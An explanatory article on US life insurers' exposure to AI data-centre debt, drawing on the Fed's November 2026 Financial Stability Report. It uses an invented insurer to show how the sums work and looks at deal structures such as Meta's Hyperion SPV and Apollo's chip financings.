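# AI data-centre debt in US life insurers' portfolios

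## The November 2026 reports and how a life insurer works

AI infrastructure debt is money borrowed to build or equip data centres and other advanced computing, whoever the borrower is. US life insurers own some of it for much the same reason they own other bonds. They have promised customers payments that fall due years or decades from now, and need investments that will provide the cash. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published its first close examination of how companies finance the data-centre boom. It named life insurers among the investors that hold the riskier part of the debt.

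Being on that list is, by itself, little evidence that an insurer will lose money or fail to pay its policyholders. An insurer can hold a lot of AI infrastructure debt and receive every payment on time. If it does lose money on the debt, its own cushion takes the loss first, so it can still pay every policyholder in full. Only a loss bigger than the cushion leaves the insurer short of what it owes policyholders, and even then state safety nets pay part of the shortfall.

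### What the Federal Reserve reported

The Fed publishes a *Financial Stability Report* twice a year, in which its staff look for weaknesses that could turn a shock into a crisis. The edition of 13 November 2026 had a new section, "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that none of the five previous editions, going back to 2024, had such a section. The closest was a discussion of AI and algorithmic trading in the November 2025 edition.

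The Fed's point about insurers starts with leases. When a large technology company signs a long lease on a planned data centre, a developer with a modest credit standing can borrow against the expected rent. The technology company's creditworthiness then supports a debt that it did not issue and that does not appear among its own borrowings. Across seven large firms, the Fed counted more than $3 trillion of leases not yet begun, guarantees and similar commitments.

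In Lichtenberg's account of the report, four kinds of investor hold the riskier slices of AI data-centre debt: high-yield bond funds, which buy bonds with weak credit ratings; life insurers; business development companies, which are investment funds that lend mostly to small and mid-sized firms; and other private debt vehicles. The wording is slightly broader in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), where the same investors hold riskier "debt and equity". The difference matters for judging the risk, because a project's equity owners get paid only after all its lenders.

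The Fed said who holds the debt, but as reported it gave no dollar figure for life insurers, named none of them, and did not claim that any had lost money. It does not follow that risky slices make up most of what insurers own in this field, because insurers can also buy ordinary bonds from Microsoft or Alphabet. The Fed did give a figure for banks. Lichtenberg reports that the biggest US banking groups have nearly $1 trillion at stake across technology companies, developers, utilities, and the private credit vehicles and special-purpose companies that stand between them. The Fed also stress-tests those banks every year, while life insurers answer mainly to state regulators, who set common rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC).

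Those regulators had taken an interest months before the Fed's report. In June, *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026) reported that the NAIC was scrutinising the credit risks of data centres and wanted to know whether the ratings on the debt would hold up.

According to 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查*, a Hong Kong news report, the Fed saw some protection as well as danger in the arrangements, because large technology companies might absorb losses in a downturn and so limit the damage to the rest of the financial system. Those companies would then prove far more exposed than the debts on their balance sheets suggest. A strong tenant bound by a long lease helps protect a life insurer that has lent to a developer, but how much depends on the terms of the lease or guarantee and on whether it covers the part of the debt the insurer owns.

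The Fed's other finding about life insurers predates the data-centre section and concerns their leverage, or assets relative to capital. The Federal Reserve's *November 2025 Financial Stability Report Overview* (2025) placed life insurers' leverage in the top quartile of its history, meaning that at least three-quarters of past readings were lower. The law firm Orrick (2026), summarising the May 2026 edition, reported that leverage at the largest life insurers was still in that range. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the November 2026 edition for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, appears to describe leverage at the largest life insurers as still high by historical standards. Its wording is loose, so the May reading is firmer.

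樊's summary lists the finding on data-centre debt under business borrowing and the one on insurers' leverage under the financial sector. Leverage affects how well insurers could absorb a loss, from this debt or any other, because the higher it is, the larger the share of their capital that a given percentage loss on assets uses up. It doesn't measure how much AI infrastructure debt they own, since they were already highly leveraged a year before the Fed wrote its data-centre section.

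### The survey

Coverage of the report also emphasised a survey in which 87% of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. In September and October, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked contacts at broker-dealers, banks, investment funds and advisory firms which shocks they thought most likely to threaten financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months.

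The autumn panel had 23 contacts, so 87% means that 20 of them mentioned AI. In the spring, 10 out of 20 did. If one fewer had mentioned it in the autumn, the figure would have been 83%. The rise from half the panel to nearly all of it is still large, but in panels this small, a few answers change the percentage substantially.

Each contact could name several risks. The table gives the autumn results as 信報財經新聞 reported them, with the number of contacts each percentage implies.

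| Risk named | Share of contacts | Contacts out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87% | 20 |
| Broad correction in risky assets | 52% | 12 |
| Higher long-term interest rates | 48% | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 43% | 10 |
| Sustainability of government debt | 43% | 10 |

These figures count mentions, so a contact who thought an AI-driven crisis barely possible added as much to the first row as one who expected it by spring. The 87% is therefore not a probability, and the rows are not ordered by severity. 樊 reports that respondents expected the worst consequences from cyberattacks and government debt. The Fed also stated that the survey does not represent its own views or those of the New York Fed, so the ranking of AI first is not the Fed's own.

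"AI" was also a broad category. Respondents included high share prices, cyberattacks that use AI, complicated ways of financing AI projects, and the risk that the capital spending might not pay off. Only some of these concerns involve debt, and a respondent could have named AI without thinking of insurance. The survey shows that people in the markets grew much more worried about AI in general between spring and autumn, but it is weak evidence about life insurers.

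The survey also closed before Jensen Huang resigned in November as chief executive of Nvidia, a chip maker and one of the companies at the centre of the financing. The report's cut-off date, 28 October, was before his resignation too.

### Governor Barr on opacity

On 16 November, three days after the report came out, Fed Governor Michael Barr gave a speech in Milan titled *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026). It was his fourth speech in a year devoted entirely to AI. Barr cited the report's new section and warned that these arrangements are so opaque that "it is hard to know where risk resides" (quoted in Lichtenberg). He argued that this can make a selloff worse once investors turn pessimistic.

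Suppose a large data-centre project runs into trouble. Cautious investors who don't know which funds and insurers lent to it might pull back from every firm that could have, instead of only those that did. A sound insurer with no part in the project could then face higher borrowing costs or a lower share price. Barr was describing how markets might behave, and the remark is not evidence that insurers have hidden losses. It does explain why a regulator would want to know who holds what before anything goes wrong.

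On the same day, Fed chair Kevin Warsh said that Board staff had begun to model AI scenarios ranging from a growth boom to an AI disappointment.

### How a life insurer makes money

A life insurer takes money now and pays it back later. With life insurance, it pays when the customer dies. With an annuity, the customer pays now in return for guaranteed interest or income later. Annuities matter more here because many are close to savings products, and whether the business is profitable depends on what the insurer earns on the savings.

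In a simple annuity with invented numbers, a customer pays an insurer $100,000 and the insurer guarantees 5% a year for five years, so it owes $127,628 at the end. If the insurer buys bonds that yield 6% and reinvests the interest at the same rate, it will have $133,823. The difference of $6,194 has to cover the sales agent's commission and the insurer's operating costs, and the rest is profit. The *spread* is the gap between what an insurer earns on its investments and what it credits to its customers, here one percentage point a year.

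In the meantime, state rules require the insurer to record *reserves*, the amount it must set aside for what it expects to owe policyholders. In essence, it works out the future payments and discounts them to today at an interest rate that the rules limit. Discounted at 5%, the $127,628 comes to exactly $100,000. If the rules allow only 4%, it comes to $104,901, which the insurer must record as a debt on the day it receives $100,000. It has to cover the other $4,901, plus the commission, from its own capital. Selling an annuity can therefore use up an insurer's capital at first, even if the sale turns out to be profitable.

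Premiums go into the *general account*, the pool of assets that an insurer owns to back its guaranteed promises. The customer has a claim on the insurer, not on any particular bond in the pool, so if a bond defaults, the insurer still owes the $127,628. With some products, such as variable annuities, the customer's money usually goes into a *separate account*, and the customer takes the gains and losses. Industry totals often combine the two. For example, the figures for life insurers' assets in the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector* include both general and separate accounts, so they are too large a base for calculating the share of the guaranteed pool in any one kind of debt.

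An insurer's *surplus*, its cushion against losses, is its assets minus its liabilities under state accounting rules. Those rules let a life insurer carry most of its bonds at roughly what it paid for them, adjusted over time towards the amount the borrower will repay. A drop in a bond's market price therefore usually does not change surplus, so long as the insurer expects the borrower to pay and does not have to sell. Surplus falls when the borrower defaults, or when the insurer concludes that it will not get all its money back.

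Finally, an insurer that owes money in 20 years does better to buy long-dated debt whose payments arrive at about the time it has to pay its customers. If it bought one-year bonds instead, it would have to reinvest 19 times at rates nobody can know in advance. Because annuity holders usually face a charge for taking their money out early, the insurer can also own some investments that it could not sell quickly, which generally offer a higher yield for that reason. A loan to a data-centre developer, repaid out of many years of rent, has much of what such an insurer is looking for.

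### An invented insurer

A fictional insurer, Larkfield Life, makes the sums easier to follow. It has $100 billion of assets in its general account and $92 billion of liabilities, most of them reserves for annuities and life insurance. That leaves $8 billion of surplus.

Larkfield's assets are 12.5 times its surplus, so every 1% it earns or loses on its assets equals 12.5% of its surplus. This benefits the owners in a good year. If the assets yield 5.5%, the company credits an average of 4.25% on its liabilities, and it costs $0.9 billion a year to run, profit before tax is $0.69 billion, or 8.6% of surplus.

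Now Larkfield moves $10 billion, a tenth of its assets, from ordinary corporate bonds into private loans that pay 1.5 percentage points more.

| Larkfield Life, one year | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Investment income | $5.50 billion | $5.65 billion |
| Interest credited to customers | $3.91 billion | $3.91 billion |
| Running costs | $0.90 billion | $0.90 billion |
| Profit before tax | $0.69 billion | $0.84 billion |
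| Profit as a share of surplus | 8.6% | 10.5% |

Investment income has risen by less than 3%, but profit has risen by 22%. Few other decisions open to Larkfield's managers would raise profit so much so quickly, and this one required no new customers. However, the table does not account for defaults. Part of the additional 1.5 points compensates Larkfield for holding a loan that is hard to sell, and part for the risk that the borrower will default. If loans like these lose half a point more a year on average than the bonds they replaced, a third of the gain is gone. Such losses are seldom spread evenly, so several good years can pass before a bad one shows whether the additional yield was enough.

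The size of a holding is a poor guide to the harm it might do, as Larkfield's balance sheet shows. Suppose $2 billion of its new loans, equal to 2% of its assets and a quarter of its surplus, went to data-centre developers. If the developers repay the loans, Larkfield loses nothing. If they default and Larkfield recovers 70 cents on the dollar, it loses $0.6 billion, and its surplus falls from $8 billion to $7.4 billion before any tax effect. That loss would wipe out most of a year's profit, but Larkfield would still have $99.4 billion of assets against the $92 billion it owes, and its policyholders would have lost nothing.

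### Why annuity sales raise the demand for yield

Americans have been buying annuities in record amounts. Recamara (2026) reported the record in June in *North American life insurers hold firm despite market turbulence*, an article on the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS's view of the industry, and added that the sales figures hide a deeper question about what insurers do with the money.

The simplest effect is that the insurer has more money to invest. It owes interest on the cash from each new annuity from the start, so it cannot wait long for attractive investments. If Larkfield sells $5 billion of annuities in a year, it has to find $5 billion of long-dated debt to buy, on top of whatever it needs to replace maturing bonds. Ordinary corporate bonds can absorb much of that money, but large private loans have the advantage that the insurer can invest several hundred million dollars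 in a single deal.

Competition pushes in the same direction. Someone choosing a five-year fixed annuity can compare guaranteed rates as easily as the rates on savings accounts, and many buyers will take the highest one from a company they trust. An insurer that needs a spread of one percentage point can offer 5.5% if its investments earn 6.5%, but not for long if they earn 6%. In the earlier $100,000 annuity example, raising the bond yield from 6% to 6.5% lifts the insurer's margin over the five years from $6,194 to $9,381, an increase of about half. The insurer can keep the extra margin, or use some of it to offer customers a higher rate and take business from rivals. Once a few insurers offer higher rates, the others must find more yield, accept thinner margins or sell less.

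Growth also reduces an insurer's surplus relative to its assets. When Larkfield takes in its $5 billion, assets rise to $105 billion and liabilities to at least $97 billion, while surplus stays at $8 billion at most. Assets are now a little over 13 times surplus, up from 12.5, even though no investments have gone bad. Strong sales push leverage up unless the owners put in more money, the company keeps its profits, or another insurer takes over some of the business. This may be part of the reason the Fed finds life insurers' leverage so high by past standards, though the Fed's readings alone cannot show how much of it comes from annuities.

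Insurers' purchases fit the account. Rosanes (2026), in *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators*, put their holdings of private illiquid bonds at $807 billion in 2025 and linked the growth to annuity sales and an intensifying search for yield. Two months later, Rosanes (2026), in *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook*, reported that nearly half of life insurers' bonds are privately placed, meaning the borrower sold them directly to a limited group of investors.

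Neither number measures AI infrastructure debt. Life insurers have bought privately placed bonds for generations, many of them from dull, reliable companies, and the $807 billion covers private lending to all sorts of borrowers. Both figures also leave out some AI infrastructure debt, because the large technology companies sell bonds to the public as well. The numbers do show that life insurers were already used to buying very large amounts of debt that rarely trades by the time data-centre developers needed to borrow.

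## What counts as AI infrastructure debt

A Microsoft bond and a loan to a developer that plans to rent a building to Microsoft are both AI infrastructure debt if the money builds a data centre. The two can pay for identical data centres, but Microsoft can repay the bond from its whole business, while repayment of the loan depends on a company that may own one unfinished building and have one customer. AI infrastructure debt has grown so fast that credit analysts now separate AI-linked borrowing from the rest when they study new issues, as The Information reported in *AI Data Center Debt Is Showing Up Everywhere*.

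The definition includes data centres that do little or no AI work, since a lender seldom knows what its borrower's tenants use their computers for. Whether debt counts as AI debt matters less to an insurer than who owes the money and what property the lender can take if the borrower stops paying (the *collateral*). A data centre without a tenant may be poor collateral.

### The main instruments

The table gives typical maturities and ratings, but individual deals often fall outside them. On the scale most agencies use, AAA is the highest rating and BBB- is the lowest investment-grade rating. Debt rated below BBB- is high yield.

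| Instrument | Who owes the money | Collateral | Usual maturity | Usual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's ordinary bond | The technology company | None | 3 to 40 years | AA to BBB |
| SPV bond repaid from a hyperscaler's lease | A company that owns one project | The project and its lease | 15 to 25 years | A+ to BBB- |
| Construction loan | The developer's project company | The site, the unfinished building and any signed lease | 2 to 5 years | Often none |
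| Developer's high-yield bond | The developer or its project company | Usually the project | 5 to 7 years | BB or B |
| Security backed by rents | An SPV that owns several data centres | The buildings and their leases | 5 to 7 years expected, up to 30 allowed | Mostly A or BBB |
| Security backed by a mortgage | A trust that holds the mortgage loan | A mortgage on the building | 2 to 10 years | AAA to B, depending on the slice |
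| Loan secured on AI chips | The company that owns the chips | The chips and customers' contracts | 3 to 6 years | Unrated to investment grade |

A hyperscaler's ordinary bond is unsecured, and investors rarely ask for collateral while the company is healthy. The company owes the interest whether its new data centres are full or empty, and it can pay from any of its revenue, such as advertising or software sales. 樊 reports that technology companies with investment-grade ratings issued most of the advanced-computing debt in the Fed's count, although the total now also includes private loans, structured credit and project finance.

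With an SPV bond, the technology company is usually the tenant, and the SPV owns the campus, collects the rent and passes it on to bondholders. The bondholders' only claims on the tenant come from the lease and any guarantee. Lawyers at Clifford Chance, which advised on Meta's Hyperion deal, argue in *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) that rating such a bond amounts to rating the lease. Lenders want an initial lease term long enough to repay the debt, often 15 years, because rating agencies give little or no credit for renewals that the tenant can refuse. Lenders also want the tenant to pay for taxes, insurance and maintenance, so that these costs don't come out of the rent, and to have no right to leave just because it no longer needs the space.

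Smaller lease clauses can matter nearly as much. If the tenant can withhold rent whenever the local grid cuts its power, the bondholders bear part of the risk of power cuts. Clifford Chance suggests capping these deductions, or having the tenant pay full rent and be credited for the outage only from cash left after the SPV has paid its lenders.

Two bond deals that one sponsor brought to market about six weeks apart give a rough idea of how much a strong tenant affects a bond's rating and yield. At River Bend in Louisiana, a hyperscaler guaranteed the rent of an unrated tenant, and S&P and Fitch rated the bonds BBB-. At Beacon Point in Texas, the tenant was an investment-grade hyperscaler. Moody's rated those bonds Baa2, one notch higher, and investors accepted a yield about 0.2 percentage points lower. Clifford Chance cautions that the tenant may not explain the whole gap, because different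 agencies rated the two deals and their timing and construction protections also differed.

A developer without such a bond needs money long before it collects any rent. Usually a bank or private-credit fund lends for the construction, and the developer repays that loan by selling longer-term debt when the building is finished and leased. For example, a developer might borrow $800 million for three years, open on time, and then sell $900 million of bonds against a 15-year lease. The bond buyers' money repays the construction lender, so that lender depends on the builder finishing and on investors still wanting data-centre bonds three years later.

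High-yield bonds leave more of the construction risk with investors. According to Clifford Chance, deals fall into this group when the tenant has no rating, or when the hyperscaler's support is capped, absent or due to start only with the rent. A guarantee that starts with the rent does not protect bondholders if the data centre never opens.

Once several data centres are running, their owner can move them into an SPV and sell securities repaid from the combined rents. Such a security typically has an *anticipated repayment date*, years before the legal deadline, by which the owner plans to refinance it. If the owner misses that date, cash that would have gone to the owner goes towards paying off the debt. This is not a default, but investors may get their money back much later than they planned. In October 2024, S&P Global looked at a related market, for buildings whose tenants pay the running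 costs, and counted about $2.8 billion of rated securities with such a date in the next 12 months, or 15.2% of the amount outstanding. Investors in these securities therefore rely on others being willing to refinance the debt, as well as on the tenants.

In a mortgage-backed security, a trust holds a mortgage loan on a building and sells slices of the loan. The trust pays the top slice first, so a single data centre can support both an AAA security and a B one. An insurer's risk therefore depends on which slice it owns.

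AI chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, so loans against them are short. The borrower, often a cloud company that rents out computing, aims to repay the loan from its customers' contracts before the chips are obsolete. Chip makers sometimes add a *residual value guarantee*, a promise to make up the difference if an asset is worth less than a set amount on a set date. If a maker guarantees that a batch of chips will be worth $300 million in four years and they sell for $120 million, it pays the lender the other $180 million. The guarantee gives the lender a second company to collect from, but both companies depend on demand for AI computing. Chip designers may also own shares in the borrowers, which the Fed, in 樊's summary, links to "circular financing".

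The table has no row for private placement because a borrower can sell almost any of these debts that way. Clifford Chance lists it among the usual ways to pay off a construction loan. The collateral, maturity and rating depend on the deal. The lender relies on the same borrower as in a public sale, but it can negotiate the terms and will probably have to keep the debt until it matures.

### Meta's Hyperion deal

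Hyperion is a 2.064-gigawatt data-centre campus that Meta is developing in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 a special-purpose vehicle named Beignet Investor LLC issued $27.3 billion of debt to pay for it, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. The private-credit firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% of the Hyperion joint venture and Meta owns 20%, according to Greenberg Traurig (2025), a law firm that acted for one of the buyers. Accounts differ on whether Beignet is the joint venture or Meta's partner in it, but Meta is not the issuer of the bonds in either case.

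Blue Owl put in $2.5 billion of equity, according to TipRanks' *A Behind-the-Scenes Look at How Meta Raised $30 Billion*, or $2.2 billion, according to the certification company AI CERTs. With either figure, debt makes up about 92% of the money, so only about 8% is equity that would absorb losses before the bondholders do.

Greenberg Traurig reports that funds managed by the bond investor PIMCO bought the most. The asset manager BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new investment* (2025). Neither is a US life insurer, but asset managers do invest insurers' money, as the next section explains.

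The Hyperion bonds mature in 2049, but Meta has committed to rent the campus for only four years, with "options to extend", according to its press release as quoted on the reference page *Hyperion SPV*. TipRanks reports that Meta chose four-year terms over a 20-year lease to help keep the debt off its books. Clifford Chance still lists Hyperion among the deals in which a lease runs to the bond's maturity, which can be true only if Meta keeps renewing.

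A four-year lease could not have supported a 24-year bond by itself. Meta's residual value guarantee on the campus persuaded lenders and set off a bidding war, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). If Meta ends the lease or declines to renew it during the first 16 years, it must make a cash payment, up to a cap, according to *Study*, findvalue23's newsletter analysis of the deal. Meta also covers construction costs beyond 105% of the budget. If the work runs late, Meta still pays full rent and gets credits back gradually. With those promises in place, S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta.

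The bonds pay 6.58% a year. Findvalue23 puts the cost of Meta's own bonds due in 2053 at 5.44%. On the full $27.3 billion, the gap comes to about $311 million a year. Findvalue23 rounds the gap down to one percentage point and estimates the extra cost at about $6.5 billion by 2049, assuming no principal is repaid before then. Part of the gap may reflect differences in maturity and in how easily investors can sell the bonds. The bonds appeal to buyers because they yield over a percentage point more for a rating one notch lower.

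Meta pays more in return for keeping the $27.3 billion off its balance sheet. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) reported that Meta's auditor, EY, accepted this treatment but flagged it as a critical audit matter, a label for the hardest judgements in an audit. The treatment makes Meta look less indebted, but the bondholders' claim on Meta depends on the contracts.

### Who pays if Meta leaves

Meta can leave every four years. Beignet would then sell the campus and pay the bondholders first and itself afterwards. If the sale brought in less than the bondholders were owed plus Blue Owl's investment and a profit on it, Meta would pay the difference. This account comes from *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*, in which the environmental law group Earthjustice asks Louisiana's utility regulator to examine the deal. The filing omits the cap on Meta's payment,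 which matters if the campus is worth very little.

The following table uses invented numbers for a case in which Meta leaves after eight years, when Beignet still owes $24 billion, and the guarantee is capped at $20 billion. It leaves out Blue Owl's claim on the guarantee to keep the arithmetic short.

| What happens | Bondholders get from the sale | Meta pays bondholders | Bondholders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
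| Campus sells for $26 billion | $24 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Campus sells for $10 billion | $10 billion | $14 billion | Nothing |
| Campus sells for $2 billion | $2 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| Campus sells for $10 billion and Meta cannot pay | $10 billion | Nothing | $14 billion |

While the guarantee lasts, Meta would bear losses from a fall in the campus's value long before the bondholders did. The bondholders' main risk is that Meta gets into serious trouble at a time when few other companies want a data centre that size.

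The real cap may be higher than the invented one. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) adds up the commitments in seven technology companies' filings and puts all of Meta's guarantees for other companies at $28 billion in mid-2026. If most of that is for Hyperion, the guarantee could at first cover nearly all the bonds even if the campus sold for nothing. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment "not probable". That is Meta's own forecast, though Meta also has more say than anyone else over whether it leaves the campus.

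The guarantee also lasts only 16 years, so it will end before the bonds mature in 2049 unless it starts in 2033 or later. If Meta left after that, the bondholders would have only the campus to rely on for repayment, and their risk would depend on how much of the debt Beignet had already repaid.

Meta has since used another SPV, Sopaipilla, for a $12 billion bond to fund a campus in El Paso, Texas, and had to accept higher borrowing costs, according to Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing*. Oracle has kept more of its data-centre debt on its own books, and the rating agencies have criticised that debt. Capacity also reports Moody's warning that short leases and residual value guarantees can make hyperscalers' obligations look smaller than they are.

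### The Fed's totals

By the Fed's measure, borrowers issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 by October, about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023. Its share of investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies rose from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. An insurer that bought that market's new bonds in 2026 in proportion to their size would have put nearly a third of that money into advanced computing without setting out to. The share in its whole portfolio would be much lower, because most of its bonds would date from earlier years.

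Those figures measure new borrowing. The Fed estimated that borrowers still owed more than $1.1 trillion in October 2026, counting only public debt. That estimate leaves out private deals, which make the full total harder to measure and include some of the debt that life insurers are most used to buying. Definitions also vary, and EconoTimes cites another estimate that put AI-related issuance in 2026 at $599 billion.

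The Fed's count of more than $3 trillion of other commitments covers Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. More than $1 trillion of it is rent on leases that the companies have signed but that have not begun. The remaining $2 trillion or more consists of guarantees and *take-or-pay contracts*, in which a buyer promises to pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less. A company that agrees to buy $500 million of computing a year and then needs only $300 million still pays $500 million.

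None of the $3 trillion is borrowed money. Lichtenberg reports that the Fed describes the figures as undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. Rent of $1 billion a year for 20 years counts as $20 billion in the total, but discounted at 5% a year it is worth about $12.5 billion today. The companies also get something in return for most of these payments, such as buildings, electricity or chips.

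Cape Fear Advisors' own count from the filings came to $3.18 trillion.

| Commitment | Amount | Largest company in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Leases not yet begun | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329.1 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707.0 billion |
| Guarantees for other companies, at their caps | $115 billion | Alphabet, $51.4 billion |

Guarantees are the part that most resembles a promise to repay someone else's debt. They make up only about 4% of the total but are growing fast. In August 2026 Nvidia signed a guarantee for a campus in Ohio, capped at $105 billion, which alone would raise the share to about 7%. Nvidia pays only if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay, so the cap is a poor guide to how much it will owe.

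Adding the $3 trillion of commitments to the $1.1 trillion of debt would count much of the money twice. If a developer sells a $12 billion bond against a lease with $20 billion of rent, the bond counts as debt and the rent as a commitment, but the developer uses that rent to pay the bondholders. Double-counting also occurs within the commitments at Hyperion, where Meta's measure of its maximum exposure adds the rent to the guarantee on the buildings. For an insurer that holds the developer's bond, the commitments mainly indicate who else has promised to pay.

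### Three hard cases

Suppose Microsoft sells a $10 billion bond "for general corporate purposes" in a year when it spends far more than that on data centres. Microsoft could fairly say either that the bond paid for the data centres or that profits paid for them and the bond paid for dividends. The Fed thinks hyperscalers' strong cash flows reduced their need to borrow until 2026, so the link to data centres is weaker for their older bonds. Technology companies issued most of the $680 billion, so a broad count probably has to include many bonds like this one. They should be counted separately from loans to projects, because Microsoft will owe the $10 billion even if every new data centre fails. Assessing an insurer's dependence on Microsoft would also require looking at the developers that borrow against its leases.

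A utility's bond for a new power plant is better left out of AI infrastructure debt, even though a data centre may be the only reason to build the plant. It can be recorded as a related risk, much as the Fed included utilities when it added up banks' exposure. At Hyperion, Laidley, a company that Beignet now owns, signed the electricity contract with the utility Entergy Louisiana. But the utility owes the money on its own bond and usually repays it from all its customers' bills, at prices that a state regulator approves. A power plant can also serve other users if the data centre closes. Debt for power generation would count if a developer built generators on the campus and borrowed against the data centre's lease to pay for them.

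Mobile-phone towers are the easiest of the three to exclude, because they contain no advanced computing and phone companies pay the rent. But investment firms often group them with fibre-optic cables and data centres as "digital infrastructure". Suppose Larkfield Life, the invented insurer, reports $3 billion of loans to digital infrastructure, of which $1.3 billion went to towers, $0.7 billion to cables and $1 billion to data centres. Only the $1 billion for data centres is AI infrastructure debt, so counting the whole category would triple the true figure.

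## How the debt reaches a life insurer

Larkfield's $1 billion of data-centre loans could have reached it by any of four routes. Its own staff might have bought the debt from the borrowers. An asset manager that owns or advises Larkfield might have made the loans and placed them with Larkfield. A fund might have bundled the loans and sold Larkfield notes backed by the bundle. Or Larkfield might have passed some of its annuities to a reinsurer in Bermuda, which then bought the debt.

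The table shows who gets paid on each route and who, after the project's own shareholders, loses money first if a loan goes bad.

| Route | Who picks the debt | Who earns fees | Which investor loses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase | The insurer's staff | Banks that arrange the sale | The insurer |
| Loan from a related asset manager | The manager, within the insurer's limits | The manager and the banks that help it | The insurer, and through it the owner |
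| Packaged debt | The fund's manager | The manager, arrangers and rating agency | Whoever owns the package's equity |
| Bermuda sidecar | The sidecar's asset manager | The manager, plus a commission for the insurer | The sidecar's outside investors |

### Buying the debt directly

To sell bonds, a hyperscaler or developer pays banks a fee to find buyers. At Larkfield, an analyst studies the offer, an investment committee approves it, and the bond goes into the general account. Larkfield then collects the interest and bears the loss if the borrower defaults, while the banks keep their fee in either case.

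Larkfield can usually sell a public bond within a day if there is bad news. A private placement is much harder to sell, so Larkfield may negotiate protections such as a cap on how much more the developer can borrow. Bonds issued under a US rule known as 144A fall in between. Borrowers can sell them to large institutions without registering them with the securities regulator, and the institutions can trade them with one another. Large SPV bonds are often 144A bonds, which some statistics on "private" debt include and others leave out.

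Many life insurers pay an outside firm a yearly fee, usually a small percentage of the assets it manages, to invest for them. The firm chooses the bonds, but the insurer owns them and bears the risk. News reports tend to name the firm that placed the order, so PIMCO's and BlackRock's purchases of Hyperion bonds may include some made for insurance clients.

The same uncertainty surrounds the largest chip financing so far. On 20 November 2026 Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of notes to buy Nvidia chips and related equipment for SpaceX. The anchor investors were BlackRock, Goldman Sachs Asset Management and accounts that the investment firm KKR advises, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026). KKR backs a life insurer, Global Atlantic, but these accounts could belong to any of KKR's clients.

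Outside managers took on a larger role as insurers competed to sell annuities. S&P Global (2026) links this to insurers' need for higher yields when spreads on some traditional assets were narrower. Some managers signed contracts to invest for insurers, and others bought insurers outright.

### Apollo and Athene

Apollo Global Management is the best-documented example of a manager that owns an insurer. It manages about $1 trillion. In January 2022 it merged with Athene, which has sold more retail annuities in the US than any other company in each of the past three years. Apollo earns fees for managing assets, including Athene's. As Athene's owner, it also receives the profit on the spread between what Athene's assets earn and what annuity holders receive. On Apollo's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), management reported record combined earnings from fees and spread.

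The first step is *origination*, which means finding a borrower, agreeing terms and providing the money. Apollo's originations grew from $60 billion in 2020 to $309 billion in 2025, according to Athene's *"Affiliated" & "Related Party" Assets* (2026). Athene and the funds and accounts that Apollo runs for other clients each take a share of every suitable deal, and an in-house unit sells the rest to outside investors. By the end of 2025 Apollo had originated about 73% of Athene's invested assets. It also oversees nearly all the remainder, which is mostly cash, Treasuries and public bonds.

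How much Athene keeps varies a great deal. When Apollo financed a stake in Intel's chip factory in Ireland in 2024, outside investors took 49% of the debt. In two other deals, involving Sony and BP, Athene lists no outside investors at all. (A chip factory isn't a data centre, so the Intel debt falls outside AI infrastructure debt, but the method is the same.)

In January, Apollo announced a deal in which it used that method for AI chips (Apollo, 2026). The terms come from *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, Apollo's summary of the notes.

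1. Apollo and the investment firm Valor Equity Partners created an SPV to buy $5.4 billion of computing equipment, including Nvidia chips. Valor led the raising of $1.9 billion of equity, and those equity investors lose money first. Valor manages the fund behind the purchase, work for which managers normally charge a fee.
2. Apollo led $3.5 billion of lending to the SPV, at a fixed 7.375% until February 2031. A rating agency gave the notes a private investment-grade rating. The lenders have first claim on the collateral.
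3. The SPV leases the chips for five years to Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, which guarantees the lease. The tenant also pays for upkeep, insurance and taxes.
4. Apollo can leave the notes with its funds and affiliates or sell them on. Whoever owns the notes at the time of a default takes the loss, after the equity investors.

Equity makes up 35% of the purchase price, against about 8% at Hyperion. The lenders need the larger cushion because chips lose value much faster than a campus does, and the lease ends at about the time the notes fall due. If SpaceX pays the rent throughout, the value of five-year-old chips may never matter to the noteholders.

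Apollo described the lenders as "Apollo-managed funds and affiliates". Athene is an Apollo affiliate, so it may well own some of the notes, but the description does not establish whether it does or how much it owns. Other insurers may also own debt from Apollo's lending to xAI. Catenaa's *Apollo nets 250mn in paper profits from xAI support* reports that Apollo resold some of this debt at the issue price of 99 cents on the dollar, and that insurers and asset managers wanted to buy it.

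Many firms can earn money from a single deal. In June 2026 Apollo (2026) announced a larger deal, providing $35 billion of financing for computing equipment from the chip designer Broadcom, initially to supply the AI company Anthropic. Eight banks, four law firms and an accounting firm had roles in it. Morgan Stanley was Broadcom's lead adviser and also helped sell part of the debt to investors. Firms in these roles usually earn most of their fees when a deal closes, and do not return them if the debt later goes bad.

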